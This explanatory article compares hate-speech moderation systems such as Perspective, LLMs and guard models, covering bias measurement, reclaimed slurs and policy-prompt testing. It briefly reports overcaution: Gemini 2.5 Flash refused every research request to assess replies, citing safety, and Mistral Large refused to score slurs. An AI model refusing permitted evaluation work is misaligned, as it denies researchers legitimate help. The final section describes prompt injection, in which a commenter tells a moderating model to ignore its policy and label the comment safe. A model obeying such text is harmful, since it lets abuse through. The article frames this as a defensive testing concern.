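The archive lets a developer compare a new classifier with Perspective on the archived texts, but it cannot score new ones. A tester can no longer swap "Christian" for "Muslim", or misspell an insult, and see how Perspective's score changes, unless the archive already contains both versions. The team has asked Jigsaw to release the models and the raters' guidelines, which would solve this problem.

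### How the replacements work

A site that needs a new classifier can use a general language model, a moderation endpoint or an open guard model. A moderation endpoint is a service that scores text on categories its provider has defined. A guard model is a language model that its developer has trained further to recognise unsafe text.

| | General language model | Moderation endpoint | Open guard model |
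|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Gemini 3.5 | OpenAI's omni-moderation-latest | Llama Guard 3 |
| Source of the rule | A policy the site writes | The provider's categories | Categories learned in training, though some models also read a policy |
| Output | Whatever the site requests, such as a label and a reason | A score for each category | "Safe" or "unsafe", with a category |
| Who controls updates | Usually the provider | The provider | The site, which can keep its own copy |

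To use a general model, the site sends it a prompt containing the site's policy, the comment and instructions on how to answer. The site's software then reads the decision from the model's answer. The software can also obtain a score by comparing how likely the model is to answer "Yes" or "No" when asked whether the comment breaks the policy. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) explains that Google's ShieldGemma, a guard model that takes a policy as input, produces its scores this way.

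Meta's Llama Guard 3 has 14 hazard categories, one of which is hate. Developers built many guard models to check chatbot conversations, and a request for dangerous instructions looks very different from an insult under a news article.

Sites that switch to a replacement can still face unannounced changes. OpenAI can change the model behind the name "omni-moderation-latest", so test results from spring may not apply to the service in autumn. A site can keep an open model unchanged, but the site must then update it when new slurs appear.

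Speed and cost also limit the choice. Kath and colleagues report that platforms typically reserve language models for grey areas such as sarcasm and let smaller classifiers handle the rest. Abuse that a small classifier confidently labels as acceptable may never reach the better model.

### The same sentences on seven systems

For *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Neil Fasching and Yphtach Lelkes of the University of Pennsylvania tested whether it matters which moderation system a site chooses. They generated 958,500 hateful sentences, 7,668 for each of 125 groups, by combining interchangeable parts in every possible way. Each sentence starts with "all" or "some", names a group and adds a hateful phrase. Most also contain one of 70 incitements, which range from mild hostility to calls for a particular harmful act.

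The groups include religions, races and disabilities, but also people with particular political views or interests, such as "woke people" and animal rights activists. The researchers used slurs to name some groups. Every group appears in the same sentences, as in Jigsaw's templates.

The seven systems were Perspective, the OpenAI endpoint omni-moderation-latest, a Mistral endpoint built on an 8B model from October 2024, and four general models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large 24.11 and DeepSeek V3. The general models are now several generations old. The researchers asked them for a score and a yes-or-no decision but deliberately gave them no definition of hate speech.

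Average scores for the hateful sentences ranged from 0.51 for Perspective to 0.94 for Mistral's endpoint, with GPT-4o at 0.57. The ranking of the systems also varied by group.

| Average score for hateful sentences | About "woke people" | About Christians |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral endpoint | 0.943 | 0.970 |
| Mistral Large | 0.739 | – |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.646 | 0.711 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.538 | 0.642 |
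| Perspective | 0.508 | 0.588 |
| GPT-4o | 0.464 | 0.588 |
| OpenAI endpoint | 0.417 | 0.814 |

OpenAI's endpoint gave the lowest score for "woke people" and the second-highest listed for Christians. This may reflect OpenAI's definition of hate, which covers religion but not political opinion, rather than an error. Perspective measured toxicity, which does not depend on a group's legal status. Some of the disagreement therefore arises because the systems measure different things, and the general models had to infer which definition the researchers intended.

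The standard deviation across the seven systems was above 0.2 for 98 of the 125 groups. Scores varied least for groups defined by sexual orientation, race and gender, and most for those defined by education, shared interests and class. Hateful sentences about sexual orientation averaged 0.82, compared with 0.50 for interest groups. Scores close to 1 have less room to differ, which probably explains part of the closer agreement.

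Annenberg School for Communication's *AI Platforms Are Inconsistent in Detecting Hate Speech* quotes Fasching as saying that Facebook, Instagram and X don't make clear which models they use. Users therefore can't know which of these patterns, if any, applies to their posts.

### How the flagging point moved with the group

Different scores don't always lead to different decisions, because each system has its own threshold. Fasching and Lelkes estimated where each system switched from allowing a sentence to flagging it. They fitted a logistic curve to the scores and decisions for each group:

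Probability of a flag = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b × score))

The values a and b determine the curve's position and steepness. The flagging point is the score −a/b, where the probability is one half.

The two endpoints had fixed flagging thresholds, about 0.40 for OpenAI and 0.629 for Mistral, so a sentence scoring 0.5 would be flagged by OpenAI's endpoint but not by Mistral's. Each threshold is the same for every group, so any unequal treatment by these endpoints comes from the scores.

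In the general models, the flagging point varied by group. For Mistral Large, it was about 0.4 for Christians and "woke people", about 0.5 for Asian people and above 0.6 for slurs against Black people. At a score of 0.45, the model would usually have flagged a sentence about Christians but not one about Asian people. A site that uses such a model's yes-or-no decisions cannot assume that the same score leads to the same decision for every group.

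Some of these estimates are uncertain. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o had flagging points of almost zero for the worst slur against Black people. But Claude gave sentences with that slur an average score of 1.0, so there were hardly any low scores to show where it would stop flagging. Mistral Large often refused to score sentences with slurs, which makes its results for those terms uncertain too.

### Praise for a hated group and praise with a slur

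The researchers also tested 318,750 positive sentences. Most systems gave those without slurs average scores below 0.02, but Perspective and Mistral's endpoint gave them averages of about 0.1. Mistral's endpoint scored praise of Ku Klux Klan members above 0.99, while OpenAI's scored it at 0.03.

The researchers treat high scores on positive sentences as false positives. That is too simple for positive sentences about the Klan, because many platforms forbid praise of hate groups. The result from Mistral's endpoint would suit a site with such a rule, while OpenAI's would suit one that bans only attacks on protected groups.

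They also tried sentences such as "All [slur] are great people". For racial slurs, especially those against Black people, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave scores from 0.855 to 0.998 and OpenAI's endpoint gave scores from 0.018 to 0.142. Claude treated the slur as harmful regardless of the rest of the sentence, while OpenAI's endpoint gave more weight to the friendly tone. The test can't show which was right because it had no human labels or stated rule.

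### Two measures of uneven scoring

Ren, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When to Invoke*, propose a way to detect uneven scores while a language model is in use and then correct them. Their method, FairToT, takes a sentence such as "[group] should not be allowed to live here" and asks the model for the probability that it is hateful. It asks once with a blank in place of the group and once for each group. The change caused by naming a group is:

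Sensitivity = score with the group named − score with the blank

FairToT summarises the sensitivities with two indicators. Sentence Fairness Variance is the variance across groups for each sentence, averaged over all sentences. It is high if the same sentence gets different scores for different groups. Entity Fairness Dispersion is the variance across sentences for each group, averaged over all groups. It is high if naming a group has an unpredictable effect.

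The dispersion measure can miss a constant bias. Suppose naming Muslims always raises the score by 0.20 and naming Christians never changes it. The effect for each group is the same in every sentence, so the dispersion is zero. Sentence Fairness Variance would detect this bias, so a tester needs both measures.

FairToT corrects a sentence when a combined risk reaches 0.35:

Risk = ½ × (sentence variance, capped at 0.25, divided by 0.25) + ½ × (average entity variance)

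This trigger looks much too high, because under the published formula the paper's own example of bias would almost certainly not lead to a correction. In that example, a model scores the same sentence 0.88 for Black people, 0.69 for white people and 0.82 for immigrants. The variance of these scores is about 0.006, which adds only 0.013 to the risk. To reach the trigger, the entity variance would have to be about 0.67, which would require a group's name to raise some scores and lower others by around 0.8.

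When FairToT intervenes, it tells the model that scores for the different groups should be within 0.02 of each other. Lower variance afterwards shows that the model followed this instruction, not that it understands the sentence better. Garg and colleagues found that forcing scores together made a toxicity classifier miss more abuse, so a test of FairToT also has to report missed abuse.

### Newer models and guard models on real posts

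*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models on text posts, some with images, from the social network Bluesky. Each model received Bluesky's categories, the principles behind them and detailed rules, about 3,000 words in total. The table gives the results for 1,000 randomly chosen posts.

| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
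| Gemini 3.5 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Gemma 4 | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| Llama Guard 4, Bluesky's policy | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Llama Guard 4, its own categories | 0.09 | 0.42 | 0.14 |
| Bluesky's own system | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.22 |

In a random sample of posts, every post that Bluesky's system flagged was a violation, but the system missed 88% of the violations. Gemini 3.5 found far more, although almost half of its flags were mistakes. Only 2.7% of the posts broke the rules, so recall was measured on fewer than 30 posts, and each one changes it by about four percentage points.

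Llama Guard 4 did worse than Llama 4 Scout, the general model Meta adapted to make it. On another 1,000 posts from news organisations, universities and similar accounts, none of which broke the rules, Llama Guard 4 flagged 15% with its own categories and 4.5% with Bluesky's policy. Llama 4 Scout flagged 2%. Training on one set of categories seems to have made the guard model less able to apply another.

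The results provide little evidence about hate speech in particular, because most of Bluesky's labels concern nudity, sexual content, graphic images or self-harm. Majumdar and colleagues also did not compare errors between groups, so a good F1 here is no evidence that the models treat groups equally.

*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) found that two language models failed in different ways on about 1,400 items from seven existing benchmarks, roughly half of them harmful. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of the harmless items and missed 8% of the harmful ones. OLMo-2-7B flagged 10% of the harmless items and missed 54% of the harmful ones. The newer GPT-5.4-mini flagged 10% of the harmless items and missed 19% of the harmful ones.

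Llama-3.1-8B flagged a harmless item that described coming out to one's parents as hard but freeing. OLMo-2-7B accepted a statement that disabled children should not be allowed in public schools. Testers had found the same two faults in Perspective, which also flagged harmless text and accepted abusive text.

Four older guard models in the study raised fewer false alarms than the general models did on average. But Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of the harmful items, and ShieldGemma missed 50.2%, partly because its policy covers only four kinds of harm. The benchmarks include requests to chatbots as well as social media text, so these are not error rates for a comment section.

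### Reclaimed slurs

Chance and Chang tested whether the replacements handle reclaimed slurs better than Perspective. They used 300 posts, 100 for each of three slurs, and at least five members of the relevant community had judged each post. The systems included Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma 9B, WildGuard and GPT-4o. Most of the models date from 2024, although the study appeared in November 2026.

About 59% of the posts used the slur in a reclaimed sense, and WildGuard flagged all of them. Agreement with the community's majority judgement was low for every system, between −0.10 and 0.30 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was lowest for the n-word, where almost every system did worse than chance.

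The comparison is somewhat unfair to the guard models. The annotators assumed that the author belonged to the group when they judged what the word meant, while the guard models received only the text. Something other than the slur could also have triggered a flag, but the researchers counted every flag as a judgement that the slur was derogatory. Still, a model that flags all reclaimed uses would silence the people who write them, whatever triggered the flags.

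The researchers then added definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompts. GPT-4o and Gemma 2 improved, while Llama 3.1 8B got worse. The models' explanations began to repeat words from the definitions, such as "camaraderie" and "pride", even though their decisions often didn't improve.

When the researchers added a sentence to ShieldGemma's policy stating that reclaimed language is allowed, the model's F1 for recognising reclaimed use rose from 0.45 to 0.64. Its average violation score fell by 0.13 for reclaimed posts, but also by 0.06 for derogatory ones. Much of the gain therefore resembles the effect of raising a threshold.

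### Testing the rule as well as the comment

Researchers tested Perspective by rewording comments and checking how the score changed. When a language model is given a written policy to apply, the policy is also an input, and its wording can cause errors. A tester can paraphrase the policy without changing its meaning and check that every decision stays the same, or amend it and check that decisions change for the texts the amendment covers and for no others.

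Hu paraphrased the instructions for four models on three benchmarks. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the model's main error, either over-flagging or missing abuse, stayed the same. This is a weak test of stability, because error rates can change a lot before the main error switches. Hu also swapped the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag", leaving the rule unchanged. The main error then switched in four combinations, all involving Gemma-2-9B or OLMo-2-7B.

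The amount of detail in the policy also matters. When Majumdar and colleagues added detailed rules to a bare list of categories, the models flagged roughly half as many random posts. Yet 95–96% of each model's decisions stayed the same across versions of the policy, because most posts are harmless under any version. A tester should therefore report changes among the few flagged posts separately, since a stability figure for all posts hides them.

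Barreto, Roesti and Tahaei (2026), in *Alignment Inertia*, tested amendments on 500 tweets. They first asked Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 to allow or remove each tweet without giving them a policy. They then supplied either a permissive policy, which prohibited only explicit dehumanisation of protected groups, or a strict one, which prohibited all slurs and offensive language.

| Decisions that changed | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
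|---|---|---|
| Removed at first, then allowed under the permissive policy | 50.9% | 73.4% |
| Allowed at first, then removed under the strict policy | 48.0% | 58.1% |

The researchers interpret the unchanged decisions as resistance to the new policy. But they apparently counted every tweet the model had first removed as a conflict with the permissive policy, and every tweet it had first allowed as a conflict with the strict one. Both policies should remove a tweet that explicitly dehumanises a group and allow a harmless one. The table therefore understates how often the models followed the new policy. A better test would include only tweets for which the new policy requires a different decision.

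An amendment can also break decisions that were right before. Badhe and Tiwari (2026), in *Why Policy Prompts Are Not Enough*, track this with a simple formula:

Change in accuracy = (errors fixed − correct decisions broken) / number of texts

Suppose a site adds a sentence about counter-speech to its policy and tests the change on 1,000 comments. The change fixes 30 errors and introduces 20 new ones, so accuracy rises by only one percentage point even though 50 decisions change. If 15 of the 20 new errors are harmless comments about Muslims that the filter now flags, the filter has become more biased despite the gain in accuracy.

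Badhe and Tiwari's method, LEDGER, leaves the policy unchanged and learns extra rules from 240 to 480 labelled examples. The model checks exceptions, such as quoted hate speech, before the rules that define violations. It names the rule behind each decision so the software can revise rules that cause new errors. In the best case, the method reduced false positives on texts about particular groups by 24.1 percentage points. However, it depends on accurate labels, and the labels are often doubtful in two of its three test collections, HateXplain and the Social Bias Inference Corpus.

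Running HateCheck's 3,728 cases with five wordings of a policy takes 18,640 decisions, and a site would have to repeat the test whenever the model changed. *Case as Judge* proposes doing without the prompt. Its system compares a new post with past cases, and each case that is similar enough counts as a vote for its own label. A site changes the rule by relabelling cases, so the policy's wording no longer matters, but a wrongly labelled case can affect every post that resembles it.

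### Refusals, interfaces and instructions hidden in comments

A language model can also refuse to judge a text, which Perspective's scores did not allow for. Mistral Large did so with slurs. *Dual Standards* (Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tried to use Gemini 2.5 Flash to assess its own and GPT-5's replies to sensitive statements, but Gemini blocked every attempt, citing safety reasons. A tester has to decide whether to count a refusal as a flag, a miss or a case for a human moderator, and the choice can change both error rates.

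In their main test, in October 2025, Lipphardt and colleagues sent 100 sensitive statements to Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 through each model's chat website and developer interface. A separate classifier labelled 82% of the website answers as moderated, compared with 58% of those from the developer interfaces. Human judges often disagreed with the automated ones, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The study measured whether the models' own answers were moderated, not how the models classified other people's comments. It still gives testers a reason to use the same interface as the site being moderated, since results from a chat website may not apply.

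Policy prompts also create a new way to evade a filter, called prompt injection. A commenter adds text addressed to the model, such as an instruction to ignore the policy and label the comment safe. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* identifies this risk and recommends using language models only to assist human decisions. Robustness tests for these models should therefore add such instructions to abusive comments, along with the misspellings and code words that testers already use.
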